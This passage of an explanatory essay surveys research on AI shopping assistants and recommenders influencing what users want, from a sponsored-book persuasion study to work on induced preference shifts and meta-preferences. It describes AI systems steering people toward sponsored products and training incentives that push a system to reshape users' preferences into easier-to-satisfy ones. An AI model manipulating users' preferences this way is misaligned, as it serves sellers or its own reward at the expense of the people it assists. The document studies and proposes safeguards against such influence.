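Salvi and colleagues also let participants exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuaded readers really wanted the book they chose. The result could also mean that most participants cared little which book they got, which would make them easy to influence. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly changed in the search group.

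Even without a sponsor, an agent can influence people by choosing which features to bring up. In a controlled experiment with much older recommendation software, people gave a feature more weight in deciding what to buy when the software included it, and the effect could last into later choices made without the software. GATE's check for shifts in users' views might not have caught such changes.

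Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that training a system to keep users satisfied over a long period also gives it an incentive to shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose estimating such shifts before a recommender goes live and penalising the harmful ones. *DiscoverLLM* would need a similar safeguard if used with real customers, because it rewards the assistant for every new intention. Real people don't have the fixed tree that prevents the assistant from creating desires in the simulated user.

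Some influence on preferences is worth allowing, since a beginner who learns about lug depth forms a new preference and is probably glad of it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests asking people what they want their preferences to be, because users often consent to a recommender changing their tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the concern to AI systems in general and calls for measuring and governing their influence on what people come to want.

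Shops have an interest in where they draw this line. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* used that name for recommendation software because it helps buyers while also influencing them on behalf of sellers. ChatGPT's shopping features now accept promotions directly from merchants. A version of the sweater study could measure this influence by showing each participant a different random set of sweaters and comparing the preferences they state. If people who saw mostly high necklines wanted high necklines more often than the others did, the examples would be steering them.
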